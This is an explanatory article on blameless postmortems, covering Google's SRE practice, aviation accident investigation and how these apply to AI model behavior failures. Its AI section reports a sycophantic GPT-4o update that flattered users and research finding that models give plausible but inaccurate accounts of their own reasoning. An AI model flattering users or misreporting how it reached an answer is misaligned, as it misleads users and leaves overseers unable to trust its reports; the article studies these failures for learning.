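# Blameless postmortems for AI model failures

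## What a blameless postmortem is, and how a model failure differs from an outage

A blameless postmortem is a written review that examines the conditions behind a failure without blaming individuals. Software companies write them after outages, in which a service stops or degrades measurably. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish similar accounts of behavior failures, in which a model runs normally but says or does something its developer did not want.

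### Definitions

The usual definitions come from *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the 2016 book by Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running. It defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the causes and the follow-up work. A blameless postmortem starts from the working assumption that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had, so its writers try to explain why that information was incomplete or wrong. The rule exists because people who expect punishment stop reporting problems.

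An invented outage shows the difference. A company runs a chatbot, and one afternoon every request to it fails for 19 minutes. A report in the blaming style might read:

> At 14:05 Dana set the request timeout to the wrong value and took the service down. Dana should have checked the units. We have reminded the team to take more care.

A blameless report of the same afternoon might read:

> At 14:05 an engineer set the request timeout to 30, meaning 30 seconds. That field takes milliseconds, while every field around it takes seconds. The reviewer also read the value as seconds. Our tests set their own timeout, so they passed. Our tool applies settings to all servers at once, so nobody saw a single server fail first. We will put the unit in the field's name, test with the real value, and apply new settings to one server before the rest.

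Both versions record the same act. The second also lists contributing causes, which are conditions whose absence would have prevented the outage or confined it to one server. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, gave the idea its standard form in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He wrote that each cause is insufficient alone and that the causes produce an accident "only jointly". He called the search for a single root cause "fundamentally wrong" and attributed it to the social need to blame something specific. Google's chapter is less strict and uses both "root cause" and "contributing cause".

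If the tool had changed one server first and the engineer had noticed it failing, Dana's slip would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Hospitals use the same term. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a US government primer on patient safety, describes a nurse who hands one patient's pills to another patient in the same room, who notices and refuses them. A more confused patient might have swallowed the pills, so the conditions that led to the mistake deserve as much study as if that had happened.

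### Where the practice came from

Aviation and medicine developed this approach before software did. The psychologist James Reason distinguished a "person approach", which blames the person closest to the error, from a "system approach", which considers all the contributing factors. *It is time to talk about people* recounts how Reason pictured an organization's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident getting through when the holes line up. John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, brought this thinking to web services in 2012. *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a post on Allspaw's blog, Kitchen Soap, applied Cook's account of causes to software outages. An essay for Etsy's engineering blog followed the same year, and also appears on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. It describes a cycle in which managers punish an engineer,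 other engineers stop talking about what they do and see, managers then know less about how the work is done, and errors become more likely. Etsy's remedy was to let engineers give a detailed account of their actions, expectations and assumptions without fear of punishment. Allspaw described this as part of a "just culture", a policy that protects honest mistakes but not recklessness. Google's book made the practice widely known four years later, and credited healthcare and avionics with its origin.

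Etsy (2016), in the introduction to its guide for people who lead these reviews, describes a case that shows why the detailed account is needed. After a nine-minute outage, the engineer told the meeting, "I just wasn't paying attention, I guess." The group was ready to record "engineer error", but the facilitator asked the engineer to go back over the release step by step. While doing so, the engineer brought up the page of test results, which showed eight failed tests. The engineer had read the number as zero, and most people in the room misread it too, because the page used a small italic font with slashed zeros. The engineer's explanation was sincere but almost no use in finding the cause, which came out only when others looked at the same page.

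### What goes into a chatbot

A lab builds a chatbot's model in stages. In pretraining, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, the lab trains the model further on examples of good responses written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the qualities the company tries to score: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behavior.

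Running the model for users adds a system prompt, a harness and servers. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and a single sentence in it can change the model's behavior without retraining. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an instruction that Anthropic added for its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in September 2024, telling it not to call news from after its training period unverified or a rumor. The harness, which the paper calls scaffolding, is the software that assembles the model's prompts and connects it to memory, tools and settings. It can cause failures of its own. For example, a coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks with tools) may fail to fix a bug because the harness never passed it all the error messages. The servers do the computing, usually for many users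 at once.

### Why behavior failures are hard to localize

When the serving layer breaks, engineers can generally identify the part that failed. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 production incidents from April to June 2025 by cause. About 60% were failures in the inference engine, the software that computes a model's output, mostly timeouts and exhausted resources. Infrastructure problems, such as bad machines and misconfigured deployment templates, caused about 20%, model configuration 16% and operations 4%. Roughly five of the configuration failures showed up as invalid output, so an investigator who sees strange text from a model should still rule out the ordinary causes.

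The cause of a behavior failure is often hard to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their answers. OpenAI contrasted this with model bugs that show up in a metric and "point back to a specific change". The habit grew over several model generations before anyone found its source.

One difficulty is that a model failure may not repeat. A chatbot normally picks each word partly by chance, weighted by the model's probabilities. Engineers can make it always take the most likely word, but the output still varies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which one open model, with the chance switched off, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces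 of words). Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The researchers traced this to rounding. A computer rounds as it adds, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. That order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, which in turn depends on what other people are asking. With routines that fix the order, all 1,000 answers matched, though in a separate speed test the best such version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. The effect is worse in models that write out long reasoning before answering. A tiny early difference can grow into a different chain of reasoning and a less accurate result, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. An investigator who replays a bad request once and gets a good answer has therefore learned very little, and needs many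 runs to measure how often the failure occurs.

A model failure also has no faulty line of code to find, because labs do not write a model's behavior. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the model learns its own strategies in training, and that these are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for every word it writes. Researchers can trace some of these strategies. Anthropic's team found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. As of March 2025, though, the method captured only a fraction of the computation and took hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words. Learned behavior can also spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors only under an optional "Nerdy" personality setting, but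 the goblins also appeared without it.

*Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) recommends that after an AI system causes harm, engineers first look at what changed since it last worked acceptably, then vary the components one at a time. That works poorly when many changes arrive together. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it sycophantic (it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses). The update combined a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory, fresher data and other adjustments. OpenAI's early assessment was that each had looked beneficial individually and that together they "may have played a part". Ezell and colleagues observe that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. This fits Cook's account of jointly sufficient causes. If the harm comes from a combination,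 testing each change alone may not reveal the problem. Four changes make 16 possible combinations, and for changes to training, each test means training another version of the model.

People also have to agree that something went wrong. An outage needs little interpretation, because requests either fail or they don't. The GPT-4o update was an improvement by the measures OpenAI trusted most. It did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The update was a failure by the standard of conduct in the Model Spec, which included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Written standards help but don't settle every case. OpenAI granted that one goblin in an answer is harmless; the problem was how many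 there were. Hospitals have long had a similar difficulty. PSNet reports that trained reviewers reading the same patient charts usually reach only moderate agreement on whether an adverse event took place.

The last difficulty is that Allspaw's method depends on a truthful account from whoever was closest to the failure, and a model will readily give an account that may not be true. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in schools, but Anthropic's researchers saw it do something different. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives general reasons for doubt: models have no access to the processes that generate their output, asking for an explanation can itself alter the decision, and a model may offer a coherent but false story out of sycophancy or plain error. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers had six leading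 models guess writers' ages, told them the correct ages and collected their explanations. The models almost always blamed themselves, and attributed the error to the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. The researchers concluded that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a readout of what happened inside the model.

There is good evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Other models then predicted what the first would answer about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

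$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 4 points out of a possible 20, or 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure. Their explanations of themselves also improved predictions more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no access to their own workings. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor, and the rate was still about 7% for the strongest models. GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men unless it swerved into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

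Better models may not fix this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models explain themselves more faithfully, while Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend with size among commercial models. Both results are averages over many test questions, but a postmortem examines one event, and nothing in the model's explanation of that event would show that it is misleading. The explanation is still a reasonable source of hypotheses. Etsy's facilitator could check the engineer's story against the screen the engineer had been reading, and an investigator of a model needs something equivalent to check the model's explanation against.

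The postmortem format, at least, also works for failures of model behavior. When OpenAI published its longer account of the sycophantic update in May 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, likened it to "a good outage postmortem" for a personality bug. It remains unclear whether labs follow the norms by investigating when they should, looking past the nearest person or fix, and making the repairs they promise. It is also unclear whether the norms are enough for such failures, since a lab could follow them all and still, like OpenAI, end up with a list of changes that may have contributed.

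## How Google writes and reviews a postmortem

Google's engineers have described their procedure in the 2016 book, a 2018 workbook and several articles. A completely rewritten edition of the book came out in October 2026, but Google's page about it still links to the older chapters on postmortems.

### Deciding to write one

A postmortem takes time, so Google doesn't expect one for every fault. Teams agree on triggers, the conditions that oblige them to write one, before anything goes wrong. Google lists five common ones:

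- Users see downtime or degraded service beyond a set threshold.
- The service loses data of any kind.
- The engineer on call has to step in, for example by rolling back a release (restoring the previous version) or rerouting traffic.
- The problem takes longer than a set time to resolve.
- Monitoring fails, which usually means that a person found the problem before any alarm went off.

Anyone with a stake in an event can also request a postmortem. Teams choose their own thresholds, which can be based on an error budget, the amount of failure that a service's reliability target allows. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* requires a postmortem when a single incident uses more than 20% of a four-week budget. Suppose a service with steady traffic has a target of answering 99.9% of requests. Its budget is 0.1% of four weeks, or about 40 minutes of complete failure, so a complete outage of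 a little over eight minutes would require a postmortem.

Some of these conditions also cover near misses. In Google's podcast episode *Postmortems with Ayelet Sachto*, Sachto, a reliability engineer, recommends considering a postmortem when a team rolls back a release before customers notice a problem, or when monitoring breaks while nothing else is wrong, because a real failure would have gone unseen. Teams can measure most of the five conditions with instruments, but a model's behavior is harder to measure this way.

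### Drafting

The team drafts in a shared online document, where several people can add data at once and others can comment. Google's incident software fills in part of the template automatically, including the timeline, chat logs, severity and who held each role. Google's workbook advises involving everyone who took part in the incident, because a team writing alone can overlook contributing causes. One person should still own the document and make sure it gets finished.

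AI now does some of this work. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes a Google system that reconstructs what responders did from chat messages, incident notes and typed commands. Other tools file the action items, assign them to engineers and export the finished postmortem. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) demonstrates the whole sequence, but on a simulated incident. It is therefore better evidence that the tools work together than that the resulting postmortems are good.

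### The Shakespeare outage

The 2016 book includes a complete sample, *Example Postmortem*, which follows Google's own template. The incident is fictional and involves a search engine for Shakespeare's works. It begins when someone finds a lost sonnet in a DeLorean's glove compartment, one of many jokes from the film *Back to the Future*.

The report opens with the date, the authors, the status of the work and a one-sentence summary of the incident, a 66-minute search engine outage during a surge of interest in Shakespeare. The impact field lists an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue.

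Under "root causes", the sample describes a combination of exceptionally high traffic and a leak in the search software. Each search for a word that appeared in none of Shakespeare's known works made the program hold on to a file descriptor, one of a limited number of handles it needs to open files and connections. Such searches were normally too rare for anyone to notice the leak, but the new sonnet contained such a word, and people searched for it. Servers ran out of descriptors and crashed in a cascading failure, where each crash leaves more work for the servers still running. The template's "Trigger" field records the event that set off the outage (the jump in traffic), not a condition for writing a postmortem.

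Two more fields cover detection and resolution. Monitoring detected the errors and paged the engineer on call. The responders then sent all traffic to one group of servers they were willing to sacrifice and expanded the rest to ten times their capacity. They also added the sonnet to the search index and fixed the leak.

The timeline lists the same events by the minute. Traffic rose 88-fold at 14:53 and the outage began at 14:54. The page went out at 14:55, an engineer found the leak at 15:18, the responders had the outage under control by 15:36, and normal service returned at 16:00. A reader can work out that the outage was detected after one minute and the leak was found after 24. Sachto warns that writers often skip the intermediate stages, and then nobody can tell which one was slow.

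The timeline's 15:34 entry records an order-of-magnitude error in a whiteboard calculation of how many servers to add. The timeline names the engineer for most actions, but not for this one. Google's blameless postmortems can evidently name who took an action, but not who was at fault.

The "Lessons learned" section has three lists: what went well, what went wrong and "where we got lucky". The third is for near misses. In the sample postmortem, a mailing list of Shakespeare enthusiasts happened to have the text of the sonnet, and the server logs happened to point to the leak. Google's Sachto suggests creating follow-up work from such luck. For example, if a developer caught a fault only because they had a dashboard open, the team should add an automatic alert.

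The sample also lists nine action items, each with a type, an owner and a status. Three are already done. The items include fixing the leak, testing the servers against searches known to crash them, and rehearsing a cascading failure.

### How a report goes wrong

The workbook compares the postmortem that Google's engineers wrote for a real incident with a deliberately bad one. Google was retiring a rack of machines that relayed and cached traffic. Its software listed the machines in the rack, then used that list as a filter to select which disks to erase. The erasure worked but a later step failed, so engineers ran the process again. By then the list was empty because the rack's machines had already been through the erasure step, and a bug made the software treat an empty filter as no filter. Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of this kind in the world. Users' connections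 went to Google's main data centers instead, and few people noticed the slightly slower service during the two days of reinstallation.

The bad postmortem blames one engineer, "dylanfour", alone. It uses phrases such as "careless ignorance" and proposes to "make humans less error-prone". Google objects that such shaming discourages candor. The explanation also doesn't help engineers fix the problem, since anyone who retried the process would have produced the same empty list.

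The other defects are less striking but do as much harm. The only number in the bad report is the incident's duration, so readers can't judge the size of the incident or check later whether a fix has worked. Even a well-informed estimate would have helped. The glossary and the section on recovery are blank, which makes the report hard for other teams to follow. Action items begin with words like "Improve", all have the same priority, and only one has an entry in the bug tracker. The report has four owners, appeared four months after the incident and went only to the team.

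The engineers circulated their actual postmortem within a week. In it, they explained their terms, gave traffic levels and cache hit ratios (the share of requests that the caching machines could answer themselves) with links to the data, and asked how the design had let one operation reach so many machines. One remedy was to stop any single operation from crossing certain boundaries between groups of servers. Three years later, a similar incident took some of these machines out of service, and Google credits the earlier action items with making it much smaller. This is a single case reported by Google itself, and it doesn't establish whether postmortems reduce failures in general.

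### Rules for action items

The most common shortcoming in Google's postmortems is a lack of follow-up, according to *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017), which draws on thousands of them. The paper's rules for action items are meant to keep them from being forgotten and make them easy to check.

Every action item needs an owner, even if that person's only job is to find someone better placed to do it. It also needs an entry in the system the team uses to track its other work. Its priority depends on the risk of leaving it undone. A P0 item directly addresses a root cause and carries a high risk of recurrence if left undone. The risk is medium for P1, low for P2 and trivial for P3. A postmortem on any incident visible to users must contain at least one P0 or P1 item.

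An action item should be worded so that anyone can tell when it is finished. "Investigate monitoring for this scenario" is too vague, and the suggested replacement is to add an alert for every case where the service returns more than 1% errors. An automatic check of a database's format before an update is better than telling engineers to check it, because the automatic check will still run when everyone is tired. The Shakespeare sample falls slightly short of these later rules. It gives no priorities, four of its nine items have no bug number, and one begins with "Investigate".

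A good plan also balances preventing a recurrence with steps that might help sooner, such as faster detection or a smaller first rollout. Teams are tempted to aim only at making a recurrence impossible, and they add alerts so specific that they would catch only an exact repeat. Lunney and colleagues recommend reading the postmortems of similar incidents first, and getting another team's agreement before assigning it work. Where a draft blames human error, they would ask whether a new hire or a sleepy engineer at 4 a.m. could have made the same mistake, and why the system let them.

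On average, Google's teams close high-priority items sooner, but among the items still open, the P1s are almost as old as the P3s. Once an item has slipped, its priority label seems to make little further difference. For this reason, the teams track closures over time and review important items with directors and vice presidents. Lunney and colleagues also tell owners to close items they will never have time for, so that the list stays believable.

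### Review, circulation and the archive

Once a draft exists, the team asks a group of senior engineers to check that it is complete. Google suggests five questions:

1. Did the team preserve the key data about the incident?
2. Is the assessment of the impact complete?
3. Does the analysis of the root cause go deep enough?
4. Is the action plan appropriate, and do the resulting fixes have the right priority?
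5. Has the team shared the outcome with the people it concerns?

The book says that "an unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed." Regular review meetings settle open comments and finalize the text.

The postmortem then goes out to the wider engineering team or an internal mailing list, without any information that could identify a user. Sachto says sharing it beyond the people who run the affected system can prevent incidents in other systems. At an earlier employer, Sachto read another team's postmortem, recognized the same problem in a different system and prevented an incident there. Comparing the two also exposed a deeper fault, which the engineers fixed for both.

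Finished postmortems go into Requiem, an internal archive that any Google employee can search. By 2018 it held thousands of them, going back to 2009. Requiem extracts details such as duration and time to detection, so teams can look for patterns across incidents. Engineers reread old postmortems in reading clubs. New colleagues act them out in an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, which the person who led the original response joins if possible.

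### What the archive shows

Because the template records causes in a standard form, Google can count them. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to the workbook, draws on a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. These are the eight commonest events that set off an outage:

| Event | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| Release of a new program version ("binary push") | 37% |
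| Change to settings ("configuration push") | 31% |
| Change in user behavior | 9% |
| Processing pipeline | 6% |
| Change at a service provider | 5% |
| Performance decay | 5% |
| Capacity management | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

Google's own releases and settings changes together set off 68% of the outages, so undoing the latest change is a sensible first response. The underlying causes are more varied. Software accounted for 41.35%, failures in the development process for 20.23%, complex system behaviors for 16.90%, deployment planning for 6.74% and network failures for 2.75%. These figures are less certain than their two decimal places suggest, because someone had to decide which category each outage belonged in. The sample also contains only events that somebody wrote up, so it partly reflects the criteria teams had chosen for writing a postmortem.

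Google has since become less satisfied with learning only from past failures. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them, in a chapter on safety engineering in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*. They call the postmortem "a very good one", thoroughly researched and clear, and use it to introduce methods for anticipating incidents, including major outages in which no single component fails.

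### How leaders reinforce the practice

Engineers look to senior people to judge whether it is safe to be candid. The best-known example comes from a company-wide meeting in 2014 on "The Art of the Postmortem", where an engineer described a thoroughly tested release that still took down a critical service through an unexpected interaction. The engineer rolled it back at once, and the outage lasted four minutes. Colleagues awarded the engineer two peer bonuses, which carry a small cash reward, and an audience of thousands, including Google's founders, applauded the quick rollback. The applause also showed everyone present that a person could cause an outage, explain it in public and be praised for handling it well.

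Leaders can undo a blameless approach with one remark. The workbook gives the hypothetical example of a vice president who says that somebody must have known the change was a bad idea, and demands to know why nobody listened. It suggests that an engineer reply by asking whether there were warning signs and why people might have dismissed them, which keeps the useful part of the question without looking for someone to blame.

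Google also warns against rewarding only the writing, since engineers may then produce postmortems and leave the action items open. Twice a year it holds "FixIt" weeks, with small prizes for the people who close the most action items. Google also says managers must allow time for the work and shouldn't hold it against a team if it writes postmortems often. Such a team may just be more honest about its failures.

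### The engineering norms

Google's guidance yields ten norms that can serve as a yardstick for other organizations:

1. Set triggers before an incident, and let anyone with a stake in it request a postmortem.
2. Preserve the data, and build a timeline that separates onset, detection, containment and recovery.
3. Involve everyone who took part, under a single owner.
4. Give the impact in numbers, with estimates where measurements are missing.
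5. Look past the person closest to the failure, to the information and systems that person relied on.
6. Write in neutral language that an outsider can follow.
7. Record where luck limited the harm.
8. Give each action item an owner, a priority, a tracking entry and an end state that someone can verify, then follow it to completion.
9. Have senior reviewers test the draft's completeness and depth.
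10. Publish promptly, circulate widely and keep the result in a searchable archive.

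## How aviation investigates accidents without assigning blame

Google's engineers review their own outages, but governments assign plane crash investigations to a separate agency. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulator may all have contributed to a crash, and any of them may soon face a lawsuit, so none can credibly run the inquiry. Governments have also written many of the agency's norms into law.

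### The international rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for accident investigations. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Each country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries of registration, operation, design and manufacture may each send a representative.

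The annex also specifies in advance which events to investigate. An accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft sustains major damage, or it goes missing. For aircraft over 2,250 kg, countries must also investigate serious incidents, which are near misses where an accident was highly probable. According to the annex, the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result".

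ICAO defines a contributing factor as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This definition is looser than Cook's account of jointly sufficient causes, since a condition can count even if the accident might have happened without it. Identifying a cause or a contributing factor doesn't imply fault.

Investigations must be separate from any proceedings to assign blame. The investigating country may not release witness statements, cockpit voice recordings, medical details or the investigators' own opinions for purposes other than the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. The investigators also can't publish the names of the people involved. As at Google, the aim is to keep witnesses candid.

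The investigators send a preliminary report to the other countries concerned within 30 days. If the accident has drawn heightened public attention, ICAO recommends publishing a preliminary report in that time, with the established facts and the progress so far. Before finishing the final report, the investigators send a draft to the countries involved, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The investigators must either work the comments into the report or, if the commenting country prefers, append them. The final report should appear within 12 months if possible. If it takes longer, the investigators must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident.

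### An NTSB investigation

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because regulators may themselves become part of an investigation, as Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains.

The first task is to keep the evidence intact. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires the aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all relevant records until the NTSB takes custody. People may move wreckage only to free the injured or trapped, to prevent further damage or to protect the public, and they should photograph and sketch its original position if they can. The operator must also keep its internal memos about the accident. Anyone who knowingly removes or hides part of the aircraft faces up to ten years in prison under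 *Title 49* of the U.S. Code. The NTSB alone decides how and when to test the evidence, so a manufacturer can't take a suspect part to examine it first.

A large airliner carries one recorder for data such as speed, altitude and control positions, and another for sound in the cockpit. Specialists examine both at the NTSB's headquarters in Washington. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight in January 2024, the voice recorder kept running after the plane landed and recorded over the event, because it held only two hours of sound. Congress has since required recorders that hold 25 hours.

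Meanwhile a team of investigators goes to the site, usually for four to ten days, and forms groups on subjects such as engines, weather and human performance. Outside organizations help staff these groups under what the NTSB calls the party system. The parties generally include the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has a right to join. A major investigation could involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

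The NTSB often invites companies suspected of causing an accident to join its investigation, because they know the equipment best and can fix it. The companies may not send lawyers, and where practicable their representatives should have had no direct part in the accident. If a company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the NTSB the findings. The NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024) restricts what these companies say in public. A manufacturer may describe its equipment in general terms, but it may not suggest that the crew acted inadequately or insist that its own product played no harmful role.

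The parties help establish the facts but, as NTSB's *The Party System* (2025) explains, take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. Each group's leader writes a factual report, which the parties in the group check for accuracy before the NTSB puts it in a public file. The parties may also submit their own proposed findings and recommendations, which go into the same file, so outsiders can see where a company disagreed. NTSB staff draft the final report, and in major cases the agency's five members vote in a public meeting on the probable cause, a formal statement of what most likely caused the accident. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a usual target of 12 to 24 months, which is longer than ICAO's.

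The NTSB can't order anyone to act on its findings. It publishes recommendations, each addressed to a particular organization, and can do so before the investigation ends. Under Annex 13, a country that receives a recommendation has 90 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, or to explain why it will do nothing. NTSB staff track each recommendation and publish its status, such as "Closed—Unacceptable Action". A 1996 Senate report put the adoption rate at more than 80%. That is a good record for an agency that can't compel action, but the rate doesn't measure how many accidents the recommendations prevented.

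### What a civil court can use

In September 1996 a fire broke out in the cargo of Federal Express flight 1406. The crew landed, but the fire destroyed the plane. Suspicion soon fell on a DNA synthesizer that belonged to Chiron and came from PerSeptive. Both companies joined the investigation as parties, and Federal Express sued them. They asked the NTSB for the full cargo list, hoping to find another source for the fire, and went to court when it refused.

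They lost, partly because the NTSB's report could not be used against them. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), provides that "no part of a report of the Board" may serve as evidence in a civil action for damages. The ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Chiron Corporation and PerSeptive Biosystems, Inc. v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1999), applies this to the whole report, including its factual sections. (The NTSB never did determine where the fire started.)

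The statute still allows investigators' own factual reports as evidence. Courts had admitted such material since at least 1951 because crash victims needed it to make their case. In 1975 the NTSB changed its rules to say that these reports are not reports of the Board. A jury can therefore see an investigator's measurements of the wreckage but not the Board's conclusion about the cause. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a later case in which the judge struck out the Board's report and the parts of an expert's statement that drew on it. Judges can admit unpublished cockpit recordings, but only under seal.

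The protection applies only to the Board's reports and only in civil suits for damages, so it would not shield an airline's or AI lab's own postmortem.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The captain countered the software more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who could not keep the nose up.

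The investigation could easily have stopped at crew error, because a day earlier different pilots had met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS used to move part of the tail, and landed safely. Indonesia's investigators published a preliminary report on 28 November, 30 days after the crash. In its public response, Boeing pointed out that the earlier crew had used the cutoff switches and that the report did not record whether the second crew had.

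The final report followed in October 2019, just inside the 12 months. It listed nine contributing factors in chronological order to avoid ranking them. The first was that Boeing had made wrong assumptions during design about how pilots would respond to a malfunction. MCAS relied on a single sensor and was not mentioned in the flight manuals or the training. The replacement sensor on this aircraft was miscalibrated, and the earlier crew's log had left out important details of what happened on their flight. The last factor was the difficulty the pilots of flight 610 had in managing the alarms and working together, and the report added that similar weaknesses had shown up in their training.

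The NTSB took part because the aircraft was an American design, and it examined Boeing's assumptions separately. In September 2019 it reported that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when MCAS moved the tail unexpectedly, but had not simulated the sensor failure that caused this. That failure also sets off several other warnings, so the pilots in the tests faced an easier problem than the pilots of flight 610. The NTSB recommended that the FAA have manufacturers account for how multiple simultaneous alarms affect pilots.

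These findings came after a second crash. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots on handling the fault, but left MCAS unchanged. On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft around the world. The preliminary report on Lion Air was published on time, but that was not enough while the main remedy still depended on the crew.

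Ethiopia's final report did not come out until December 2022, and the NTSB had the opposite objection to it. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the report included too little about the crew's performance. It also complained that Ethiopia had not appended the agency's latest comments, and published them itself. Readers have some reason to treat these objections with caution, since the NTSB and Boeing are both American. Still, a blameless inquiry doesn't have to leave out the crew's actions, and the Indonesian report covered both those and MCAS.

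### Confidential reports of smaller errors

Crashes are rare, so the aviation industry also needs to learn from mistakes that did no harm, many of which only the people involved know about. The FAA set up a voluntary reporting program in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish them, agreed to receive the reports instead. It still runs the program as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

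The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA protects the identities of people who report safety problems. Each report has a strip that identifies the sender, which NASA can use to ask them questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Before NASA publishes anything, staff remove every detail that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them for enforcement.

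The receipt is valuable to the sender. Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs past an assigned altitude and the FAA finds out from a controller. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
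- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the point when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

Confidentiality also has limits. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the identifying details.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began with about 400 reports a month. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists 106,087 reports for all of 2023, and AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. Reporting is voluntary and NASA doesn't verify the reports, so the totals can't show how often errors happen. The AIN article is about a separate program, in which reports of violations had fallen. The foundation that runs it suggested that safety might have improved, but warned that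 employees might just be reporting less.

EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed kinds of safety events within 72 hours, and lets them report anything else voluntarily. Because some reports are compulsory, the regulation has to state what will happen to people who report their own mistakes.

### Just culture

The regulation is based on a principle called "just culture", which protects front-line staff from punishment for actions "commensurate with their experience and training" but does not tolerate gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts. Each organization must consult its staff representatives and adopt internal rules on how it will apply the principle.

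James Reason, the psychologist behind the Swiss cheese picture, offered a way to draw the line in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). His tests run in order:

1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, it was sabotage.
2. Was the person under the influence of an unauthorized substance? If so, a medical reason may lessen the blame.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? This may be reckless if the procedure was available, clear, workable and correct. If it wasn't, the system induced the violation.
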